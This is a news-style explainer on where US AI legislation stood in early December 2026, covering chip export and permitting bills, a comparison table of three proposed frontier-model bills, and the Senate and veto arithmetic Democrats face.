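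After the election, Congress moved faster on federal permits and chip exports than on AI catastrophe. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would also protect households from some of the power costs of data centres. Then a scandal over whether restricted Nvidia chips had reached China revived efforts to tighten export controls. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. If rivalry with China drives legislation, we should expect Congress to act first on chips and exports. In early December, those measures were closer to a vote than any rule on frontier models.

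### The position in early December 2026

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by 4 December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The eleven other bills that came out of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called this "a frustratingly slow process".

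But the proposals had become much stronger. Hashim and colleagues, whose newsletter favours strict rules, compare three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit the pace of progress; makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |
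| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Requires a licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Has no binding federal safety standards |

The revised FRONTIER Act shows how much the election changed what Democrats would ask for. The July version would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules, according to Politico's reporting, which Lau and colleagues summarise. It also adds requirements for disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, the Republican who helped Trahan write the original, had not agreed to the changes, so she might have to proceed without him.

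Democrats will still need Republican votes, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework the White House issued in March. That framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, so a compromise on those terms could become law without addressing catastrophic risk.

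Democrats also hadn't settled who would write the bills. Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their powers. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

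Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If it became law in June 2027, companies would not have to follow most of it until December 2028.
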